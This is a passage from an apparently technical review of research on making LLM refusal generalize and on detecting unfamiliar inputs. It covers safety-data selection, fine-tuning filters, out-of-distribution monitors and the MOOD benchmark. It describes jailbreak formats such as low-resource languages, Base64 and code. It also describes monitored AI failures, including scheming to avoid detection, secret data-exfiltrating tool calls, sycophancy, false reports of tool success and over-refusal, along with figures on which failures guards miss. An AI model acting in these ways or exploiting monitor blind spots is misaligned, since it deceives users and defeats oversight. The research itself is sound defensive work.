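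Later studies help explain why reasoning could make a difference. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) took models trained to refuse directly, sampled several answers to an unfamiliar attack, and picked the best. Safety improved as the number of samples grew, so the models could evidently respond safely but didn't do so reliably. Training them to reason through safety guidelines before answering made them more resistant to unfamiliar attacks. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that disabling the neurons most important for reasoning left refusal largely unchanged. Ordinary refusal therefore seems to depend on recognizing familiar patterns, which would explain why it can fail when an attack uses an unfamiliar format.

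*SaRO* (2025) found that reasoning-based training made models safer without making harmful and harmless prompts easier to tell apart in their internal representations. If anything, the difference became less clear. Measuring coverage only from activations at the end of the prompt may therefore miss harm that a reasoning model identifies later, so developers should measure these models again after the reasoning.

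Even in a reasoning model, refusal may not spread in a useful way. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two kinds of safety training on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. With either one, the model responded safely to every direct harmful request, but less reliably when it had to infer the harmful goal from fragments in a long text. The share of harmless prompts it refused rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and to 36.4% with the other.

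After training on harmless reasoning problems, the models in *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) sometimes reasoned themselves out of refusing undisguised harmful requests. A small amount of safety reasoning data largely fixed this. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that some of the unsafe behavior left after deliberative alignment comes from the base model.

The language of the reasoning may also affect whether refusal spreads. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, a post on BlueDot Impact's blog, suggests that a model trained on safety reasoning in English may have to reproduce that reasoning in another language when a user writes in one. Translating the reasoning as well as the prompts would remove the mismatch. The post presents this explanation as plausible but not established.

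### Categories compared with languages and formats

Refusal might spread more easily between human categories of harm than between languages or formats. The failures in earlier sections seem to support this, since models that refuse many kinds of harm in English often answer the same requests in Zulu or in bold Unicode letters. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that before extra training, models rarely refused harmful requests to locate something in an image, known as grounding requests, in any category of bias. After training, they refused at high rates across all the categories of harm, so the format seems to have mattered more than the category.

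But failures in finished models are weak evidence about how refusal spreads. Developers usually include every major category of harm in their safety data but only a few languages and formats. A model could refuse across categories only because it has seen examples of each one. Only the held-out experiments avoid this problem, and their results don't clearly favor the hypothesis.

| Training data | Held-out domain | Share of the improvement that spread |
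|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Chemical and biological harm | 60–78% |
| Illegal acts | Misinformation | 78–93% |
| English, 70B model | Six less-resourced European languages | 88% |
| English, 8B model | The same six languages | 105% |

Refusal appeared to spread across these languages at least as easily as across categories, but the comparison isn't fair. The language experiment used models that had already learned to refuse, and it used European languages that the models read well and that share English's alphabet. The hypothesis is more plausible for languages and encodings that weaken the model's harm signal, such as Yoruba or look-alike letters, but none of the experiments in the table tested those.

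To settle the question, researchers need to vary category and language in a single experiment. They could take a multilingual model with no safety training, train it to refuse harassment requests in English, and test it in four domains:

| | English | Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Training domain | Only the language changes |
| Chemical weapons | Only the category changes | Both change |

Each domain would need matched harmful and harmless requests, and the researchers would have to confirm that the model understands the Zulu ones. They would also train a separate copy of the model on each domain, with the same number of examples, to see how much improvement is possible there. The same test would work for a format if Base64 replaced Zulu, provided the model can read it.

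If refusal spread to chemical weapons in English but not to harassment in Zulu, the hypothesis would hold for that model, and its developer should add examples in new languages before adding new categories. Chemical weapons in Zulu would be the most informative domain for planning the training data. If refusal spread to each of the other two domains but not to this one, training on every category in English and one category in every language would still leave gaps.

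## Choosing training examples to close a gap

When refusal doesn't spread to a domain by itself, the developer has to change the training. There are four main options:

- Add examples that activate features missing from the safety data.
- Pick examples from an existing collection where the model's own answer is furthest from a safe one.
- Remove fine-tuning data that weaken refusal.
- Train the model's recognition of harm and its refusals to rise together.

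Adding examples for missing features is the only method that requires a list of the model's domains. The other methods don't need one because they use the model's activations or answers to assess individual examples, but they may leave whole domains uncovered.

### Writing examples for missing features

*Qwen-Scope* starts from the features that no existing safety example activates. As in its coverage test, a language model writes requests from each feature's description, and *Qwen-Scope* keeps only those that activate the feature. For training, it pairs each harmful request with a refusal, adding a safer alternative where appropriate, and each benign request with an ordinary helpful answer.

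Suppose the missing feature's description is "changed payment details on an invoice". A harmful request might ask for help diverting a supplier's payment, and a benign one might ask how to confirm that a supplier's new bank account is genuine. The team discards any request that mentions invoices but doesn't activate the feature.

GPT-4 wrote the requests and GPT-3.5 wrote most of the responses. Using Gemini 3 Flash for both gave very similar results, so the method doesn't seem to depend on which model writes the examples. Li and colleagues, whose toxicity experiments came earlier, activated the target feature more reliably by first generating a few trial examples, then showing the model one that activated the feature strongly and one that activated it weakly. Writing more examples per feature, up to five, kept improving the classifier, but by less each time.

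To find out whether the new examples improve safety, *Qwen-Scope* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general instructions plus safety data from the three sources in its coverage test: natural, random synthetic and feature-targeted. The table gives percentages for prompts from WildJailbreak's test set.

| Safety data | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
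| 8,000 natural | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 4,000 natural and 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 natural and 4,000 feature-targeted | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |
| 40,000 natural | 16.5 | 43.0 | 70.25 |
| 120,000 natural | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |

With 8,000 safety examples, the feature-targeted data gave the highest accuracy by almost 6 points and came close to the result for 120,000 natural examples. But accuracy here is the average of two success rates, one for resisting harmful prompts and one for answering harmless ones:

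$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{(100 - \text{harmful answered}) + (100 - \text{harmless refused})}{2}.$$

The model trained on feature-targeted data answered 24% of harmful prompts, slightly worse than the 20% and 22% for the other two datasets of the same size. Compared with the model trained on random synthetic data, this lowered its accuracy by 2 points. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts was 15.5 percentage points lower, which raised its accuracy by 7.75 points. The whole accuracy gain therefore came from less over-refusal.

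Every percentage for the two kinds of error is a multiple of 0.5, so the team may have used only 200 prompts of each kind. In that case, the increase from 20% to 24% is eight prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in over-refusal would be 31 prompts, which is less likely to be chance. The model also largely kept its general abilities, scoring 77.03 on the GSM8K math problems, compared with 73.71 after training on 8,000 natural examples and 79.00 with no safety data.

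Less over-refusal is valuable, but *Qwen-Scope* designed the method to make the model refuse rare kinds of harmful request that ordinary safety data miss. The test prompts came from WildJailbreak as a whole, not from the domains of the missing features, so they can't show whether refusal improved in those domains. The benign examples may have taught the model that many unusual requests are harmless, which could explain the drop in over-refusal, but the experiment doesn't test this.

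### Picking the examples where the model does worst

Many developers already have more safety examples than they want to use, often when they are adapting a finished model to a task such as math or translation. This fine-tuning can weaken refusal even if the task data contain nothing harmful, and mixing in some safety examples can help preserve refusal.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, choose examples that supply a refusal the model would not have produced itself. They begin with 100 harmful requests answered by refusals and 100 answered harmfully. At each layer $\ell$, they average the activations at the last token of the answer, which gives a refusal center $C_r^{(\ell)}$ and a compliance center $C_c^{(\ell)}$. The refusal score of any request and answer $d$ is

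$$R(d) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(h^{(\ell)}(d), C_r^{(\ell)}\right) - \cos\left(h^{(\ell)}(d), C_c^{(\ell)}\right)\right],$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. For each request $x$ in the safety collection, the model writes its own answer $y_{\text{own}}$, and the method compares it with the collection's answer $y_{\text{safe}}$:

$$S(x) = R(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - R(x, y_{\text{own}}).$$

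Training then uses the examples with the highest $S$. For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the collection's refusal scored 0.140 and the model's own answer scored −0.100, so $S$ was 0.240. For a question about robbing the Louvre, the scores were 0.148 and 0.172. The model already refused that request, so the example was of little use for training.

The main experiment fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The safety examples came from BeaverTails or Aegis, two public collections. One comparison method, from *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025), keeps only refusals of harmful requests and takes equal numbers from each category of harm. The table gives the percentage of harmful test prompts that the models answered, averaged over the seven tasks.

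| Safety examples added | Llama 3, BeaverTails | Llama 3, Aegis | Qwen2.5, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5, Aegis | Mistral, BeaverTails | Mistral, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24 | 20.24 | 19.06 | 19.06 | 78.75 | 78.75 |
| Random | 59.23 | 7.50 | 50.08 | 13.77 | 88.31 | 37.77 |
| Balanced by harm category | 27.89 | 6.04 | 22.65 | 5.65 | 71.72 | 32.90 |
| DataRx | 13.70 | 4.31 | 12.29 | 4.64 | 62.43 | 29.96 |

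The headline result, a fall from 59.23% to 13.70% for Llama 3 with BeaverTails, makes the scoring look more effective than it is. Adding random BeaverTails examples made the model much worse than adding no safety data, because some of the answers comply with the harmful request. DataRx chooses only from refusals, which avoids most of this damage before any ranking. Its improvement over adding no safety data is 6.5 points. Another table in the same paper gives 17.19% instead of 13.70%, which would reduce that improvement to 3 points. With Aegis, where random examples already helped, DataRx still gave the best average for every model.

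A simpler experiment in the paper supports the main idea more clearly. Zhang and colleagues divided harmful prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered, and attached the same one-sentence refusal to all of them. Training on the prompts the model had answered worked better for all three models. Considering the model's own answer also helped when ranking examples. After training on 100 examples from BeaverTails, Llama 3 answered 3.22% of harmful prompts when the examples were ranked by the difference $S$, and 6.74% when they were ranked only by the score of the collection's refusal.

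But the score may partly measure style. In one of the top-ranked examples, the model's own answer began by advising against insulting someone's appearance, while the collection's answer was a one-line refusal. The method may therefore favor examples that replace a polite warning with a blunt refusal. Zhang and colleagues also report that better safety generally came with more over-refusal.

### Why hard examples need harmless counterparts

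In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) show how large that drawback can be. They sampled 64 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, and labeled each answer safe or harmful by a vote of three guard models. Prompts that drew both safe and harmful answers became training candidates, ranked by how often the model's answers were harmful. They paired each training prompt with one of the model's own safe answers.

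They trained one copy of the model on the hardest half of the candidates and another on a random half. They trained two more copies on the same halves plus an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, paired with helpful answers. The last column gives the accuracy calculated from these results with *Qwen-Scope*'s formula.

| Training data | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless look-alikes refused | Accuracy |
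|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 83.05 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 57.05 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 59.15 |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 72.95 |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 81.05 |

By this measure, all four copies were worse than the original model. They answered fewer harmful prompts mainly because they refused far more prompts that looked harmful, including harmless ones. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data recovered much of the loss, but one per harmful prompt was not enough to match the original model. Choosing the hardest prompts reduced harmful answers further when look-alikes were included, but also raised over-refusal by 19 points.

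This approach also depends on the model producing safe responses to train on. Gupta and colleagues had to drop prompts that the model always answered harmfully, though these were only five of 5,000. In a domain where the model almost never refuses, such as Yoruba for some models, the method could drop the prompts where training is most needed, and the developer would then have to take refusals from another source.

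### Removing data that weaken refusal

If a model refused correctly in a domain before fine-tuning but not afterward, the cause may be in the fine-tuning data. Layer-aware filtering, from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, tries to find the examples responsible:

1. *Choose a layer.* Make the weights of one layer 10% or 20% larger, then smaller, and count how many prompts the model refuses in a set of harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals. Repeat for other layers and choose the one where the count changes most. This was layer 13 in Llama 3 8B and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B.
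2. *Compute two averages.* At that layer, average the activations for harmful requests followed by refusals, and for the same requests followed by harmful answers.
3. *Score the fine-tuning data.* Subtract each example's similarity to the refusal average from its similarity to the harmful average, and remove the examples with the highest scores.

The score is much like DataRx's refusal score with the sign reversed, except that it uses one layer instead of all of them. In the main comparison, the researchers took 10,000 examples of code, medical questions or math and removed 2,000, either by score or at random. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts for which GPT-4o gave the answer the worst possible rating, after random removal and after filtering by score.

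| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 28.00 → 22.00 | 14.50 → 10.25 | 37.50 → 31.50 |
| Medical questions | 29.25 → 28.75 | 11.00 → 10.25 | 25.75 → 20.50 |
| Math | 18.75 → 18.00 | 14.50 → 14.50 | 26.25 → 25.50 |

Filtering never made the models less safe than random removal, and task performance stayed within about a point. But safety improved by under 3 points on average, and by less than one point in five of the nine results. The score does find damaging examples. Llama 3.1 answered 39% of harmful prompts from HarmBench after training on only the 1,000 highest-scoring examples from a general instruction set, compared with 18.5% after training on 1,000 random ones. But removing such examples leaves thousands of others that can also weaken refusal.

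More than half of those high-scoring examples had answers written as point-by-point lists, compared with about 28% of the whole instruction set. Someone reading the data for harmful content would not have picked out these examples.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar filter with one that rates the content of each example, using the 939,343 examples in the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data. The first filter used gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's weights. It removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. The second used a language model to rate every example against a detailed safety rubric written by people, and removed the worst-rated 20%. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts answered under one of the paper's two test conditions.

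| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 47.7 | 38 | 48 |
| 20% removed by rubric | 47.3 | 39 | 46 |
| 20% removed by gradient | 37 | 30 | 41 |

The rubric made almost no difference, while the gradient filter helped all three models and mostly preserved their abilities. Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients in a separate, smaller Qwen model, so the gradients did not have to come from the model they were training. Neither filter can teach a model to refuse requests it never refused before. If the model answered fraud requests in Zulu before fine-tuning, removing some math examples from the fine-tuning data is unlikely to make it refuse them.

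### Training recognition and refusal together

Some failures occur even though the model represents the harm, as with many of the Amharic requests that Qwen answered. *HARC* (2026), a training method for such failures, uses ordinary harmful and harmless prompts but adds a term to the loss that ties the harmfulness direction to the refusal direction.

Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the last token of the user's text, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at a marker just before the answer. For a harmful prompt, the added loss is

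$$\max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

which reaches zero only when both cosines are at least the margin $m$. For a harmless prompt, it is $\max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$, which discourages either signal. The method applies similar terms to the first 32 tokens of the answer, because the researchers found that a model sometimes recognizes harm only after it has started writing. The rest of the loss trains the model on refusals and keeps its responses to harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

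The main comparison is with plain supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The first two rows show the percentage of harmful requests the models answered. The next two show the percentage of harmless requests they refused in two over-refusal tests.

| Measure | Llama 3.1, original | Llama 3.1, plain | Llama 3.1, HARC | Qwen2.5, original | Qwen2.5, plain | Qwen2.5, HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
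| Harmful, average of four test conditions | 43.0 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 63.2 | 25.7 | 13.3 |
| Harmful, written as code | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 50.5 | 34.0 |
| Harmless, XSTest | 10.9 | 23.9 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 33.9 | 2.6 |
| Harmless, CoCoNot | 7.4 | 27.5 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 40.9 | 4.2 |
| Average score for general ability | 66.8 | 64.7 | 67.0 | 71.4 | 63.0 | 71.7 |

HARC improved on plain fine-tuning in every row. Unlike the other methods here, it greatly reduced harmful answers while keeping over-refusal near or below its original level. The new loss term may not explain all of the difference in over-refusal, though, because plain fine-tuning also lacked anything to keep responses to harmless prompts close to the original.

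Training may not close gaps in domains defined by format, such as requests written as code. Plain fine-tuning made both models answer more of these requests, even though it reduced harmful answers overall. HARC lowered the share they answered by only 6 to 8 points. The models' activations for these requests were almost perpendicular to both directions, so HARC had very little harm signal to strengthen. The researchers suggest including such formats when computing the directions. HARC's tests didn't cover low-resource languages, where it might help a model that recognizes harm but fails to refuse.

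### Comparison with selection by human categories

These results don't show that a developer should choose examples by the model's domains instead of by human categories, because nobody appears to have compared the two with equal care. *Qwen-Scope* compares its feature-targeted examples with natural and random ones, but doesn't compare them with examples written to fill gaps in a detailed human taxonomy.

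Balancing safety examples across human categories is a strong alternative, especially when there are few examples. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a smaller number of safety examples. With 150 safety examples, the model answered 27.4% of harmful test prompts when the examples were chosen at random, 23.4% when they were balanced by category, and 20.4% when they were balanced and all refusals. With 1,000 safety examples, the figures were 7.1%, 6.4% and 6.3%, so careful selection made little difference.

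In the closest available comparison, DataRx beat the category method on average for all three models and both collections. Its lead was 9 to 14 points with BeaverTails but only 1 to 3 points with the cleaner Aegis, so much of its advantage may come from avoiding bad examples. It also used information about where the model fails, which the category method did not have. DataRx ranks every example on one scale instead of selecting by domain, so its top choices could all come from the same domain.

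Reddy and colleagues' rubric isn't an equivalent test either, because it rated how unsafe each example looked and wasn't designed to cover different kinds of harm. A fair experiment would compare two datasets made by the same writer, with the same numbers of harmful and harmless examples and the same information about the model's failures. One would target missing features, and the other would fill a detailed, human-written grid of harms, languages and formats. The test prompts would have to come from a source neither dataset used. If the results were equal, the grid would be the better choice for most developers, since it needs no autoencoder.

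### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

The right choice depends on why the model fails, and the evidence for some of these matches is indirect.

| Diagnosis | Remedy to try first | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| The safety data miss the domain, and the model answers harmful prompts there | New examples written from feature descriptions, both harmful and harmless | High coverage does not prove that refusal improved |
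| A large collection includes the domain, but the budget is small | Examples from that domain where the model's own answer is least safe | Over-refusal rises without enough harmless look-alikes |
| The model recognizes the harm but does not refuse | HARC, or refusal examples from the domain | HARC needs an existing harm signal |
| The harm signal ranks prompts correctly but is too weak to trigger refusal | Recalibration, for example with the few-shot latent gate | It needs access to activations while the model runs |
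| The model does not recognize the harm | Matched harmful and harmless examples, or reasoning-based training if the model can decode or translate the request | Refusals alone may teach it to reject the format |
| Refusal worked until the latest fine-tuning | Filtered fine-tuning data, plus about 1% selected refusals | Filtering alone has small effects |
| The model refuses harmless prompts in the domain | Harmless examples from the domain with helpful answers | Harmful answers may increase |

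A developer can combine these remedies. For fraud requests in Zulu, they might write new examples, keep the harmful ones that the model answers, and pair each with a harmless request about invoices. Selecting examples separately within each domain would also stop a method like DataRx from choosing them all from one domain.

### Checking that the gap is closed

A successful repair should pass five checks:

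1. *Fresh prompts from the domain.* People or models that have not seen the feature descriptions should write the test prompts, and the developer should confirm that their activations fall in the domain. Otherwise, the model may only have learned the style of the training examples. A higher value of Cov(D) doesn't count as evidence here, since the developer chose the examples to raise it.
2. *The harm gap, with both refusal rates.* Refusal of harmful prompts should rise, and refusal of matched harmless prompts should stay about the same. Small tests can miss important changes. If two models answer separate sets of prompts, reliably detecting a difference between 20% and 24% takes about 1,700 harmful prompts for each model.
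3. *Neighboring domains.* After a repair for fraud in Zulu, the developer should test other harms in Zulu, fraud in related languages, and fraud in English. Either refusal or over-refusal may have spread. Refusal may also have fallen somewhere else, as it did for code requests after plain fine-tuning.
4. *General ability.* Standard tests of knowledge, math and following instructions should show no significant loss. The developer should also run some of them in the repaired domain, because a model could keep its English scores and get worse at answering ordinary questions in Zulu.
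5. *A control model.* Another copy should receive the same amount of training on randomly chosen safety examples, and both versions should be trained more than once. In Gupta and colleagues' study, even training on ordinary harmless prompts raised refusal of harmless look-alikes from 22.4% to 32.4%, so a change after training isn't necessarily due to the selected examples.

The developer should repeat the first four checks after any later fine-tuning, since even harmless data can weaken refusal again.

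## Detecting inputs outside the covered domains

However carefully developers choose training examples, users will send inputs that resemble none of them. A detector can flag these inputs while the model is running and pass them to another safeguard or a human reviewer. It only has to detect that an input differs from its reference data, not whether the input is harmful.

Guard models need this help because their training data also have gaps. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B on 100 unsafe requests. The model blocked 72% of them in plain English, 20% when they were hidden in code and 12% when they were encoded in Base64.

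### Distance and perplexity

One common detector measures how far an input's activation lies from the activations for the reference data. Ordinary distance works badly for this because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for the difference:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu)},$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $\mu$ is the average activation for the reference data, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together.

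Suppose activations have two uncorrelated dimensions, with an average of (0, 0) and variances of 9 and 1. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at a Euclidean distance of 3 from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are $\sqrt{3^2/9} = 1$ and $\sqrt{3^2/1} = 3$. A value of 3 is common in the first dimension but rare in the second, so a detector with a Mahalanobis distance threshold of 2 would flag only (0, 3).

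The other main signal is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right).$$

Perplexity is 4 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, and 50 if it gives every token a probability of 1/50. A model fine-tuned on the reference data should have low perplexity on similar text and higher perplexity on unusual text.

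Both signals need a threshold. Developers usually score a set of familiar, safe conversations and set the threshold so that only a small share of them score above it. With 10,000 conversations and a target of 1% false alarms, the threshold is the score that 100 of them exceed. The 1% rate holds only for conversations like those 10,000, and harmless conversations of another kind may set off far more false alarms.

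### The MOOD benchmark

To test a detector properly, researchers need failures that they know are missing from the safety data. Such failures are hard to identify for finished models because companies rarely publish those data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own guard models on a deliberately restricted dataset. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

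The guard models learned from 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, and a language model wrote answers with varying levels of harm. Feng and colleagues then tested the guards on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of this dataset:

- *Jailbreaks*, including encoded requests.
- *Missing tools*, where the assistant pretends that a nonexistent software function exists or that a failed function call succeeded.
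- *Hidden tool calls*, where the assistant secretly does something the user didn't ask for, such as emailing the user's data to a stranger.
- *Insecure code*, where the assistant writes a program with a security flaw.
- *Scheming*, where the assistant's written reasoning contains a harmful plan and an intention to avoid detection.
- *Extreme sycophancy*, where the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
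- *Controlling behavior*, where the assistant subtly steers the user toward self-destructive choices.

Of the benchmark's seven kinds of bad conversation, only jailbreaks directly concern refusal. The benchmark measures whether a monitor notices bad conversations in general, so its results apply to safety training only by analogy. All seven kinds are out-of-distribution for the guard models' safety training, but not necessarily for their base models' pretraining.

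Feng and colleagues compared four types of detector. An ensemble detector used the highest score from five guard models, which the researchers hoped would disagree about unfamiliar conversations. A perplexity detector used a model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. A Mahalanobis detector measured distance from those conversations in the guard's final layer. The fourth detector was an instruction-tuned model that rated in words how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable.

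To combine a guard with a detector, they added the two scores:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{detector}}(x).$$

The researchers chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, so they never tuned it on the unfamiliar failures. The table shows recall, the percentage of unsafe conversations flagged, for guards based on Gemma 2 9B. The threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations.

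| Unsafe conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
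| Controlling behavior | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all eight | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The paper's main result is a rise in average recall from 39% to 45%. That average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, of which the guard already caught about 91%. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, which is a slightly larger improvement but a lower final level.

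The gain was largest for jailbreaks, at almost 24 percentage points. Every combination missed more than 90% of the failures for both kinds of tool deception and for insecure code. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so a single false sentence about a failed function call barely changes it, while flattery raises it by making many tokens surprising. The Mahalanobis detector added most where activations lay away from the line from familiar safe conversations to familiar unsafe ones.

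The other two types of detector were less useful. The five guards in the ensemble nearly always agreed, and average recall fell to 37.1%. Adding the instruction-tuned model's uncertainty to the guard's score raised it to 41.2%.

The benefit also depends on how many false alarms a developer accepts. The Mahalanobis detector raised average recall only from 33.7% to 34.9% with 0.5% false alarms, but from 44.1% to 56.3% with 2%. These figures come from another set of results, which differ slightly from the main ones.

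### Detectors compared with larger guards and broader data

Feng and colleagues found that a small guard with detectors could match one about 20 times larger. A guard based on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had an average recall of 36.7% with both detectors, while one based on the 32-billion-parameter version had 36.0% without them. Much of the small guard's lead came from scheming, where it was already ahead without the detectors (35.8% against 24.8%).

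The results were different for Gemma 2. The 2-billion-parameter guard with both detectors reached 34.8%, well below the 40.4% of the 27-billion-parameter guard alone. The large Gemma guard also gained only 0.4 points from using both detectors. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained it with unsuitable settings. The results therefore support adding a detector to a guard, but they don't show how much model size a detector can replace in general.

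Broader training data might make detectors unnecessary. To test this, the researchers added six of the seven failures to a guard's training data and measured its recall on the seventh. They compared it with six other guards, each trained with only one extra failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of those six flagged it. If variety itself helps a guard generalize, the guard trained with six extra failures should catch more than the other six guards combined.

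For Gemma 2 9B, it caught more scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and more hidden tool calls (40.7% against 23.5%), but fewer jailbreaks (61.2% against 68.6%). Most other differences were small. The six guards had an unfair advantage because together they could raise more false alarms than one guard. Even so, broader data did not reliably help a guard catch a new kind of failure.

### Harmless but unfamiliar conversations

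MOOD also includes 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, to measure how often each method flags a conversation merely because it is unusual. The table gives the results for the same Gemma guards.

| Method | Average recall | False alarms on harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
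| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili conversations | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector flagged nearly every Swahili conversation, even though its threshold was set to allow only 1% false alarms on familiar conversations. Suppose a service handles 100,000 harmless conversations, 1,000 of them in Swahili. The detector would wrongly flag about 990 of the 99,000 familiar conversations and 984 of the Swahili ones, so 1% of the traffic would produce about half the false alarms. If the service blocked answers to flagged conversations, it would be almost useless in Swahili.

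Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the false alarms to 7.6% without lowering average recall. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have checked that the inputs are harmless. But developers would first have to notice each affected language or format, and 7.6% is still far above the 1% target.

The repair may also stop the detector from flagging harmful requests in Swahili, because the detector now treats the language as familiar. MOOD doesn't measure this effect because it contains no harmful Swahili conversations. The main model may still have no safety examples in Swahili, in which case the detector would wrongly indicate that the language is covered. A developer who adds harmless examples in a language to the detector should therefore also test whether the main model refuses harmful requests in that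 language.

### Counting active features

The number of active sparse autoencoder features is another sign that an input is unfamiliar. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model on simple children's stories that should contain no typos. They added one typo per word to a growing share of the words in new stories. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active at layer 6 than for clean text. Llama 3.1 8B also activated more features on exam questions with typos, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words had typos.

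Suresh and colleagues combined two signals in what they call an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

The first term measures how far the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat h$ is from the activation $h$, relative to the typical error $s$ on its training data. In the second term, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $p_i$ is how often that feature fires in the training data. A feature that fires half the time adds nothing, while one that fires 1% of the time adds about 4.6 times its strength.

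In the small model, the energy score detected stories with errors in 20% of their words with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for Mahalanobis distance. The two measures were almost uncorrelated on these stories (−0.07), but their correlation was 0.66 when 80% of the words had errors. Two reasonable detectors can therefore rank mildly unusual inputs differently by how far they are from the training data, so a developer cannot assume that there is one correct distance.

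The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. Suresh and colleagues ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, of which 4,571 succeeded. They selected the 100 features most correlated with success and found that successful prompts activated 10.2 of them on average, against 5.3 for failed ones. Some difference was inevitable because they had selected the features this way. A classifier using only the number of extra features distinguished successful from failed jailbreaks with 67.8% accuracy, compared with about 54% for guessing that every jailbreak failed.

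They also fine-tuned the model so that successful jailbreaks produced features more like those of failed ones. The jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, and the model didn't refuse more of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. This is a promising defense, but it doesn't prove that unfamiliarity caused the original failures. The training moved activations toward those that come before a refusal, which could reduce jailbreaks even if the extra features had nothing to do with the failures.

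Counting active features also requires a suitable autoencoder. The autoencoders in *Qwen-Scope* keep a fixed number of features active at each token, so the count at a single token cannot rise when the input is unusual.

### Feeding flagged inputs back into training

Yang and colleagues' AdaptiveGuard uses a detector to choose new training examples for a guard model. The guard is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, trained on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts. It works as follows:

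1. Compute the average activation for safe prompts and for unsafe prompts, with one covariance matrix for both.
2. For each new prompt, calculate the Mahalanobis distance to each average and keep the smaller one.
3. Flag the prompt if that distance exceeds the 99th percentile for the training prompts.
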